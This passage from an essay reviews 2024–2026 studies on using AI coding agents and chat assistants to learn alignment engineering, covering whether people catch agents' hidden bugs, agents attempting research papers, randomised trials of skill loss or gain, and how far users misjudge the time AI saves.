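Confidence is also a poor sign that it is time to stop checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, so they had everything BlueDot recommends.

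They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their confidence was almost as high when they missed a fault as when they fixed it. Time was a better guide than confidence, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

| Self-rated Python skill | Participants | Hidden faults fixed |
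|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against relying on BlueDot's third reason. Practice at directing agents may not teach people to check the agents' work, while knowing Python seems to help. But the groups were small, and people who are good at Python may also be more careful in general.

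Vigilance also faded quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A learner whose agent has just produced three good charts may be less likely to catch a fault in the fourth.

These tasks were single functions with written requirements. A research project has many functions, often with only rough requirements, so faults are probably harder to find. But learners may check their own project more carefully than tasks set by a laboratory.

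The other half of BlueDot's method relies on the model to find its own mistakes. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 real software changes that had each introduced a fault someone later had to fix, then gave agents the original tasks. Eleven models completed 60.7 per cent of the tasks on average, but only 14.8 per cent without introducing the same fault. When five of the models received a description of the fault, they fixed it 91 per cent of the time.

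When asked to review its own finished work, Claude Opus 5 completed the task without the fault in 35.9 per cent of cases, up from 24.5. But the share of original tasks it completed fell from 77.8 to 68.4 per cent, because some of its repairs broke code that had worked. When the first prompt asked GPT-5.6 Sol to consider unstated edge cases, its rate of fault-free completion rose from 18.4 to 31.6 per cent, with almost no loss on the original tasks. The same prompt made Claude Sonnet 5 worse on both measures.

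An agent's own tests are limited evidence as well. In *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a codebase written entirely by AI, 15 of 105 coding steps introduced errors that were corrected before commit. Eight of those errors were in the tests. The count leaves out any errors that nobody noticed.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tested agents as reviewers of proposed changes, is more encouraging for BlueDot. Claude Opus 5's five most important comments covered 71.9 per cent of known bugs, compared with 47.7 per cent for Opus 4.6. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Combining Opus 5's findings with those of human reviewers raised the total to 82.1 per cent. The human reviewers alone found 50 per cent, but that figure follows from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it isn't a fair comparison.

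So a review by a strong model is worth having, but it may be weakest at checking whether the code does what it is meant to do, which matters most in an experiment. *PROBE* (2026) compares bugs that agents find with bugs that a project's maintainers fix. Agents tended to report local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. Maintainers more often fixed code that didn't match its description. Some of that difference may come from users' complaints, which maintainers see and agents don't.

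A learner can improve on BlueDot's method by writing down what each step should do and asking a new chat where the code differs from that description. They can also have the agent run a check with a known answer. For the steering vector, they could build one from two sets of happy prompts, with 10 tokens per prompt in one set and 12 in the other. The result should be close to zero, but the faulty code would give a vector of length 50. The agent can write this check in a minute, but the learner has to think of it or recognise it as a good suggestion.

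Asking for less code also helps. Hughes and Perez report that Perez spends about three-quarters of his time on quick tests of ideas, and that one published project began as a notebook of about 50 lines. A beginner can read 50 lines, but probably won't read the thousand an agent might write without a limit.

### When agents did all the engineering

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents can do beyond programming. The agents were given the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet published, so they couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors graded the results as conference reviewers would.

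One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment work. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives inputs unlike its training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and full web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They debugged the rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. The researchers stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. Most of the colleagues the researchers had surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

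The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The personas agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It got some positive results from the first, dropped the others and settled on its approach after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

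The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later did. But it listed the serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Neither started again with a better design, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5. A conference paper is much harder than a beginner's 30-hour project, so an agent that fails at the paper could still do everything the project requires.

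The results support BlueDot's view that engineering is no longer the scarce skill in this kind of work. Plausible first ideas may not be scarce either. The agents struggled to choose data that could answer the question, to judge when a negative result was informative, to tell a fatal criticism from a minor one, and to abandon an approach while there was still time. A learner can practise all of these skills in a sprint.

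But they can do so only if they see the choices, and many of them are buried in the code. The agents hand-picked the datasets while building the experiment, and averaging over the first token in the steering example was the same kind of decision. A learner who reads only the final chart leaves those decisions to the agent, and they are the ones the experts criticised most.

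## What learners can do once the assistant is removed

In the trial by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with stronger Python skills caught more of an agent's hidden faults. Many learners now build those skills while using an assistant. Several randomised trials have tested what people can do once the assistant is removed, but their results conflict and none of them studied alignment learners.

### Developers learning an unfamiliar library

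Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a situation much like learning a new interpretability library. Their 52 participants, mostly freelance or professional developers, used Python every week but had never used Trio. This library is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow, such as a download. Half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which had access to their code and would write the full solution if asked. The other half had the instructions and web search.

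Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs. One printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to explain concepts, read code and find bugs. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing so that syntax errors would not affect the scores.

The assistant group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the control group 67, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The reported loss of "17%" is in percentage points, and equals about a quarter of the control group's average. The effect size was −0.74, which puts the average member of the assistant group below about 77 per cent of the control group. With 26 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −1.3 to −0.2. The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference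 that could easily be due to chance.

Shen did the work as an Anthropic fellow and Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, so commercial interest would have favoured the opposite result. The control group may have started slightly ahead, since six of its members got full marks on a five-question check of asynchronous programming beforehand, compared with three in the assistant group. Adjusting for speed on a warm-up task barely changed the effect.

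The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups read plenty of code, while the control group ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The median was three errors in the control group and one in the assistant group. For example, Trio starts a function in the background with `start_soon(timer)`. Someone who writes `start_soon(timer())` gets an error because they have called the function instead of passing it to Trio. To fix it, they have to understand how Trio runs functions, which the quiz covered.

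This explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type, and the trial can't separate the effect of meeting errors from everything else the control group did. Trio also reports this mistake, whereas PyTorch runs a softmax along the wrong axis without raising an error. ARENA learners have to practise finding faults that produce no error message, and the Trio tasks gave little practice at that.

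### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 people in the assistant group by how they had used it.

| What they did | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had the assistant debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
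| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had code written, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Participants who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check their code got the lowest scores and took the longest. Their approach closely resembles pasting one failed ARENA test after another into a chat. The two participants who had the assistant write code and then asked questions about it worked in almost the same way as those who delegated everything, but scored more than twice as high.

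These groups are so small that one unusual person could change an average a lot. Two of the three better groups only matched the control group's 67 per cent. On these figures, asking for explanations seems to have prevented a loss, but there is little sign that it taught people more than working alone did.

Learners who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it. This casts some doubt on Lathe's approach of having readers type every line of a tutorial, although copying a finished answer is not quite the same as following a tutorial.

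Nanda advises people learning a new library to try writing the code first and turn to a model when stuck. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions came closest to this. They ran into many errors, fixed them without help, and were still the second-fastest group on average. But nobody told participants to work that way, so the trial doesn't test Nanda's advice directly.

### Fractions and reading comprehension

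Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States and analysed results from 1,058. Participants practised on a series of problems, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem with its solution, so these participants could get the solution by typing "answer?", much as a learner could with a coding agent that can read ARENA's solution files. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

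| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, assistant group | Solved alone, control group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of what such trials can establish, gives about −0.42 for the three experiments together, but that figure is from the reading experiment, the smallest of the three.

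The first experiment probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants in the assistant group could meet this threshold by using GPT-5's answers. The rule removed 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the assistant group, which left the control group with stronger participants on average. The second experiment instead used a pretest without AI and lost similar shares of both groups, and the effect was less than half as large.

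Participants could also skip problems without penalty, and Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. In the first experiment, the assistant group skipped 20 per cent of the final problems and the control group 11 per cent. For reading, the figures were 8 and 1 per cent. In the second experiment, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

These adults already knew fractions, and a quarter of an hour with GPT-5 can't have erased that knowledge. The control group had just done the practice problems by hand and seen the correct solution after each mistake, so it may have been better prepared. Liu and colleagues also suggest that people who get answers in seconds start to expect that speed, which makes unaided work feel harder. Either effect could wear off within a day, and nobody tested the participants again later.

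It is also hard to keep online participants from using AI when they have been told not to. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use it on the final problems. In Shen and Tamkin's early pilots on one recruitment site, about a third of the no-AI group used it anyway, and a quarter still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then changed sites and recorded everyone's screen. In Liu's study, cheating by the control group would exaggerate the harm from using the assistant, and cheating by the assistant group on the final problems would hide some of it.

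### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports the best-known school experiment. About a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints, or with no AI.

According to Fan, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems and 17 per cent worse on the exam they then took without it. This 17 per cent is a proportional fall, so it isn't comparable with the 17 points in the Trio trial. Pupils with the hint version did 127 per cent better on practice and not detectably worse on the exam, though a small loss may have gone undetected. In both groups, gains in practice were a poor guide to how pupils would do alone.

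Bastani and colleagues assigned pupils to chatbots, so keener pupils couldn't choose the one that gave hints. This makes the experiment better evidence for hints than the Trio table. But the hints drew on teachers' input, which an ARENA learner who asks a general model for hints doesn't get.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) separated explanations from answers more cleanly, in a setting far from programming. Participants looked at two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being high in fat, and another question about different meals tested whether the participant had learned it. A simulated assistant helped with some of the facts, chosen at random.

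| Help from the assistant | Participants | Better choices at the time | Learned the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recommended meal with an explanation | 251 | Yes | No |
| The same, but only after the participant had chosen | 268 | Yes | No |
| An explanation without a recommendation | 221, then 300 in a repeat | Yes | Yes |

Gajos and Mamykina think people given a recommendation could act on it without thinking much about the explanation, while people given only the explanation had to use it to reach a decision. For the faulty softmax, a comparable hint would be that each query's weights should sum to one, which leaves the learner to work out which axis the softmax should run over.

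The result for people who chose first does not fit well with the common advice to make an attempt and then ask. The difference in tasks may matter, since picking one of two meals takes a few seconds, while an hour of work on an attention function leaves the learner with specific questions. The study also tested isolated facts, which participants had to remember for only part of one session.

### Trials in which the assistant helped

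In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes of Middlebury College found that access to ChatGPT raised students' unaided scores. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in half of the rooms could use any AI tool and were given a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. The rest could use only ordinary sources such as Wikipedia and the college library.

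On a test straight afterwards, the control group averaged 56.3 per cent and the AI group scored 7.2 points higher, an effect of 0.28 SD. That is roughly one extra correct answer for every three students, since the test had five questions. A week later, the control group averaged 50 per cent and the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 SD. The AI group also wrote somewhat better essays without AI then.

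The later test is safer to rely on because neither group could use AI at any point in the second session. Students in the AI group took the first test on computers where ChatGPT had been open a few minutes earlier, so any cheating would probably have raised their scores, though proctors in the room limited that risk.

Contractor and Reyes attribute the gain partly to how students spent their time. Both groups worked for about the same time, but the AI group spent roughly five percentage points less of it on writing and four more on reading and searching. Students most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts. Contractor and Reyes classed 61 per cent of the AI users as working with the tool and 9 per cent as having it do the work, with most of the rest doing some of both. The students who had it do the work handed in better essays on the day but had lost that advantage a week later, though there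 were probably fewer than ten of them.

Kestin and colleagues' 2025 study also found an advantage for AI, with students in a college physics course learning more from an AI tutor than in a class built around active exercises. That is a demanding comparison, but someone studying transformers at home doesn't have the option of such a class, so the size of the advantage is a poor guide to how much they would gain.

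Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, report positive average effects. Fan cites one from 2025, by Deng and colleagues, that put ChatGPT's average effect on performance at 0.7 standard deviations (SD). Reviewers who separate performance with the tool from learning describe the same literature as showing a short-term boost with uncertain transfer. Strohmaier and colleagues keep updating a meta-analysis limited to mathematics, and its 2026 version gave an effect of 0.42 SD, with a plausible range from 0.13 to 0.72. They also warn of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with favourable results are more likely to be published. In another review, only 21 per cent of the 56 studies were large enough to meet minimum standards for detecting an effect.

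Barcaui (2025) found contrary evidence over a longer period. On a surprise test given to 120 students 45 days after they had studied, those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way.

### Who asks for explanations

Shen and Tamkin, Contractor and Reyes, and Liu and colleagues all randomised access to the assistant, so their estimates of the average effect of access are fairly reliable, within the limits of each trial. Participants decided how to use the assistant, however, and those who asked for explanations may have been different from the start. The finding that they learned more is therefore much weaker.

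A made-up example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose half the participants are strong and would score 80 on the quiz however they used the assistant, and the other half would score 50. If 70 per cent of the strong participants ask for explanations but only 30 per cent of the others do, the people who asked average

0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71

and the people who delegated average 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 = 59. Asking for explanations had no effect on anyone, yet the groups are 12 points apart.

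Something like this seems to have happened in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, where participants reported how they had used GPT-5.

| Main use of the assistant | People | Solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| Getting answers | 189 | 65% |
| Hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| None | 37 | 89% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% |

The people who reported not using the assistant scored 12 points higher than the control group. Most of them had sent it no messages, so it can't have taught them anything, and they had practised by hand just as the control group had. They probably ignored the sidebar because they already felt confident about fractions. The three easy pretest questions had shown no significant difference between the groups, so a short pretest isn't enough to rule out such differences. Likewise, some of the deficit among people who asked for answers probably existed before they used the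 assistant. This problem doesn't affect the randomised comparison of 71 with 77 per cent.

In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students either Python or game theory. Two-thirds of the students had access to GPT-4o while they studied and did an assignment, and everyone then took an exam without it. Students who attempted problems before asking the model, checked its replies or corrected its mistakes did better on the exam than the control group. Those who copied answers, or who had access but did not use it, gained little.

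In both courses, students with more prior knowledge were more likely to use the model in these active ways. In game theory, students from higher-ranked universities were also more likely to do so. One of the categories almost guarantees a link with prior knowledge, because a student has to know some game theory to notice GPT-4o's mistakes.

In Yi and colleagues' study, students' behaviour explained only 14 to 19 per cent of the link between background and exam score in game theory, and about 31 per cent in Python. A weaker student who copies a stronger student's habits may gain something, but these figures suggest that much of the gap would remain.

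The long-term evidence is observational. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't observe their AI use, so looked for signs of it in their practice: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries while debugging.

After ChatGPT's release, users whose pattern of this kind was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6 per cent of the average gain. This held for users who did not appear on the entry lists of two elite contests that ban AI. The link was weaker among users who did appear on them, and could be due to chance. Among people who had started in the AI era and reached the university contest, a shift towards the pattern was associated with higher team scores, but the result was borderline statistically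 significant.

Yao thinks some users replace practice with AI and fall behind, while others practise with it and get through the qualifying rounds. But a programmer who is improving will also solve more problems on the first attempt, with or without AI. The Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so AI may have influenced the ratings too. The study is useful mainly because it covers years, whereas the trials cover minutes or weeks.

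### What would settle the question

Fan sorts the evidence into three tiers according to what the researchers controlled. In the top tier, they randomise the kind of help, as Bastani and colleagues did. In the middle tier, they randomise access and observe how people use it, as in the Trio, fractions and Middlebury trials. The bottom tier contains records without random assignment, such as Yao's.

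Besides the school experiment, Fan places only two studies in the top tier. In one, 968 adults practised empathic communication while a model evaluated and guided them, and improved by 0.98 SD on most measures. This resembles explaining a paper and asking for criticism, because the learner produces the work and the model responds to it. In the other, a semester-long trial with 329 students, the odds of a revision were about three times as high when feedback told students what to change as when it only prompted them to reflect. A mixture of the two did best. Novices often didn't know what to do with the reflective prompts, which is a reason to be cautious about hints that begin with a question.

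Even in these experiments, the researchers controlled only what the software offered. A pupil can ignore the reasoning in a hint and guess, and a student with a full answer can study it line by line. Fan therefore argues for measuring who did the thinking as well as randomising the help. The proposed trial would use the same model in every group and randomly assign people to receive full answers, hints, feedback on their attempt, or an evaluation of it. Researchers would test skill beforehand, then again without AI straight afterwards, after a delay, and on new kinds of problem.

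Such a trial has to be large. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 / d²

which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size d. An effect of 0.4 needs about 100 people per group, 0.2 needs 400, and 0.1 needs 1,600. Fan recommends planning for effects between 0.1 and 0.2, because everyday use is messier than a laboratory task. With 26 people per group, Shen and Tamkin could reliably detect only effects of about 0.8.

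*Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning*, a registered online trial, has a target of about 2,000 participants aged 18 to 25 with some college education, around 400 in each group. The plan is to record which kinds of hint participants click, including how often they use only the hint that eliminates wrong answers, and to test them on new situations that rely on the same idea.

Too few people study alignment for a two-group trial to detect small effects. Even if all 571 applicants to ARENA's May–June 2026 course had joined one, it would have reliably detected only effects of about 0.24 standard deviations or more. An alternative is to randomise within each person, as Gajos and Mamykina did with nutrition facts. Learners could toss a coin before each exercise set to decide between hints only and unrestricted help, then redo part of the set alone a week later. This removes differences between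 people from the comparison, but it would still be imperfect because skills carry over from one set to the next.

### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Time | What the control group had | Paid for good results | Effect on unaided scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes, with instructions to be quick | Task instructions and web search | No | −0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | About 15 minutes for the whole study | Practice by hand, with solutions after mistakes | No | −0.20 |
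| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | A set reading, the web and the library | Yes | 0.28, and 0.21 a week later |

The time allowed may be one reason the results differ. Contractor and Reyes distinguish how long people study from how much they learn per minute. Learners who can stop when the task is done may use AI to finish sooner. Their students spent the same time with or without AI, and those with AI put some of the saved effort into reading. The developers were told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them a reason to skip anything the program didn't strictly need.

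Pay may have had a similar effect. Contractor and Reyes told students that their pay depended on their performance, whereas the developers and Liu's participants received a flat fee. Someone with no reason to learn Trio or practise fractions will sensibly take the answer. But three trials are too few to separate the effect of pay from the other differences between them, and Yi and colleagues found that many students copied answers even though their exam scores affected their pay.

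The comparison also depends on what the control group did. Liu's control group spent the session practising exactly what the test required, which is hard to improve on. The Middlebury students without ChatGPT had only sources they couldn't ask questions of.

How well learners do without the assistant probably depends most on whether the test covers the work they delegated. ChatGPT could write the Middlebury students' essays, but the test covered facts and concepts that they could pick up from reading and explanations. In the Trio trial, the assistant did much of the coding and debugging, and the largest gap was in debugging. In the school experiment, the ordinary chatbot solved the kind of problem that was on the exam, while the hint version left pupils to solve it. If this is right, learners lose most on the parts of a skill that they hand over.

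### How far the results carry to alignment exercises

The Trio trial is the closest match to ARENA's coding exercises. Adults who could already program learned new ideas by completing small functions from written instructions. An ARENA learner who wants to understand attention and isn't in a hurry may lose less by using an assistant than a paid participant who had no use for Trio, but a learner racing through a 30-hour sprint is more like the participants. The direction of the result probably carries over, but its size may not. The quiz also contained no code-writing questions, so it doesn't show whether the assistant group could have written the programs again without help.

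Nobody in these trials used a coding agent that edits files and runs tests itself. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause larger losses because users have to do even less. Their guess is reasonable and fits the low scores of the people who delegated everything to the chat assistant.

Contractor and Reyes' trial is a better guide to reading papers, where an assistant mainly explains. Its students studied a technical topic they had not chosen for a fixed period, and part of their gain lasted a week. But the tests were short and covered recall and basic mechanisms, and a learner needs more than that to understand why a recovered share of 0.75 does not mean a head does 75% of the work.

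The school experiment is the best evidence for choosing hints over answers, because the researchers assigned the two versions. But its pupils had teachers, classmates and an exam date, and an adult studying alone can switch from the hint version to the ordinary one in seconds. The fractions experiments are the least similar to self-paced alignment study, since they tested a skill that people had learned years earlier. Their result on giving up could still matter to solo learners, who have no partner to keep them going, if the effect lasts beyond a single session.

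Prior experience may change the effect too. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which practising patent lawyers used AI to draft documents and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used the AI did better on that task than colleagues who had not. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, but more of them did very well or very badly. A software engineer moving into alignment may be experienced in Python but new to transformers, and could reasonably delegate much more of the Python work.

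The time between study and test limits all of this evidence. An ARENA learner who writes attention in chapter 1 may next need it months later, in a project. Contractor and Reyes tested after a week and found that some of the gain remained, while Barcaui tested after 45 days and found a loss. The two studies differed in so many other ways that comparing them can't show whether gains from an assistant fade with time.

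## How much time assistance saves, and how learners misjudge it

An assistant that leaves people with a little less skill per exercise could still be worth using if it lets them get through far more exercises. That depends on how much time it saves, and most published figures are users' own estimates.

### Claims of speed

In a 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Rob Wiblin asked Nanda whether junior people could now approach the frontier of a field faster than four years earlier. Nanda answered "Oh, so much", and said that newcomers who don't use language models are making a mistake. He thinks models are bad at expert work but fairly good at junior-level work, so they lower the barrier to entering a field. They can also point out what is missing from a newcomer's study plan.

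He didn't estimate the hours saved, and he had become a heavy user only a few months before. As in his guide, he wanted models to act only as tutors for exercises such as ARENA's, so his claim is mostly about reading, planning and building things, and we can infer little from it about how fast anyone should finish an exercise set.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

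METR explains the gap with the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. Building it by hand would have taken much longer, but the project had little need for one. Similarly, if an agent makes 20 charts for an alignment learner in an evening and only two bear on the question, the evening was not ten times as productive as one spent making those two by hand.

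Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about earlier research on how people misjudge these gains, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

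### One learner's hours

Hours recorded during study are better evidence of time saved than a learner's later recollection of how many times faster they worked. In *ARENA learning experience*, a learner lists 42.7 hours spent on parts of the 2023 course and doesn't mention using an assistant.

| Chapter | Hours |
|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 8.7 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.0 |
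| Training at scale | 10.0 |

This log would make a poor baseline for measuring what assistants have changed since it was written. The learner skipped the ray tracing exercise, three parts of the automatic differentiation exercise, some of the transformer material, and interpretability exercises that were hard to understand. The course has also added many more sets to its interpretability chapter and dropped its chapter on training at scale. A learner who finished the 2026 material in 60 hours with Claude Code could not tell from this log whether that was fast or slow.

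### ARENA's estimates of studying alone

At the end of each bootcamp, ARENA asks participants how many weeks they would have needed to reach the same proficiency on their own. The average answers refer to the four weeks of taught material.

| Topic | September 2025 (27 people) | January 2026 (29 people) | June 2026 (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
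| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The interpretability estimate fell by almost a third in nine months, while coding agents were improving quickly. The rest of the table doesn't fit the idea that better agents caused the drop. The estimate for reinforcement learning, which also consists of writing PyTorch code from written instructions, ended where it began, and the total rose slightly between January and June.

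The answers are also guesses about studying alone, which the participants never did. One person in the June cohort doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the material alone, which is hard to convert into weeks. Another felt they had learned months' worth of material in the few hours they spent building GPT-2. ARENA doesn't say whether participants imagined having an assistant when they pictured studying alone.

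The cohorts also differed in background. Twelve of the 26 people in June had or were pursuing a doctorate, compared with seven of the 29 in January and seven of the 27 in September. People who are used to learning from papers may expect to need less time alone. The June group also had fewer experienced software engineers than the January group, which could explain why its estimate for the fundamentals was a week longer.

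Between January and June, the interpretability week gained material on activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity) and attribution graphs (maps of which internal features led to an output). More material should take longer to learn alone, but several participants found the week too intense, and some reported getting only about halfway through it. ARENA asks how long it would take to reach the same proficiency alone, and someone who covered half the material needs less time to match what they learned. Participants' average confidence in interpretability after the course was 7.0 out of 10 in January and 6.3 in June, which fits this explanation.

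The estimates and the 2023 log cover very different amounts of study. ARENA participants program for six or seven hours a day, so 9.6 weeks at that pace is roughly 290 to 340 hours, about seven times what the learner logged. Two people who have "done ARENA" may have done little of the same work, so we can't tell from their total hours how much time an assistant saved.

### Trials with developers

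Randomised trials give a more reliable measure of how AI use affects the time work takes, though they have mostly involved professional developers. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to test AI on real work. The developers listed 246 tasks they already planned to do in large, mature projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use it. When they could, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

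The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Their tasks actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Economists and machine learning experts had also predicted savings, of nearly 40 per cent.

This slowdown finding is out of date because the models are several generations old and METR's follow-up had different results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial.

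| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Follow-up, new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR doesn't trust the follow-up figures and thinks the real saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. One said they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had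 taken.

Newer models may save more time. In a pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, which is much closer to an alignment learner's work than maintaining a large open-source project. People randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people with its older Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot shows how much a better model helped, not how much time AI saved overall. It also didn't test whether anyone understood the script better afterwards.

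None of these developers was trying to learn. The experts in the first trial knew their projects so well that AI had less to offer them, whereas a beginner in PyTorch may save hours on a tensor error. Learners are more likely to misjudge time as the experts did than to be slowed down as they were.

### Why learners misjudge

The developers in METR's study had worked both with and without AI and had written down forecasts, yet their impression of how AI affected their speed was wrong by about 40 percentage points. A learner usually does each exercise only once, so someone who implemented attention in 90 minutes with an assistant never finds out whether it would have taken one hour or two alone.

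Effort may also distort people's sense of time. Waiting for a reply is more comfortable than staring at a wrong table of numbers, so an hour of waiting could feel shorter. Learners may also leave out time they spend later. If they count the 90 minutes until the test passed but not the hour they spend relearning how attention works a month later, they will overestimate how much time the assistant saved.

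Learners can misjudge how much they have learned even when they correctly judge how much time they saved. They may mistake a clear explanation for their own understanding, or trust scores they achieved with help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 adults solved puzzles that required putting six objects in order using five clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes in which some of them could ask for help, and then alone again. Each request revealed the position of one randomly chosen object and deducted a fraction of a point, which reduced their bonus. The "AI" was a simulation that always gave the correct position.

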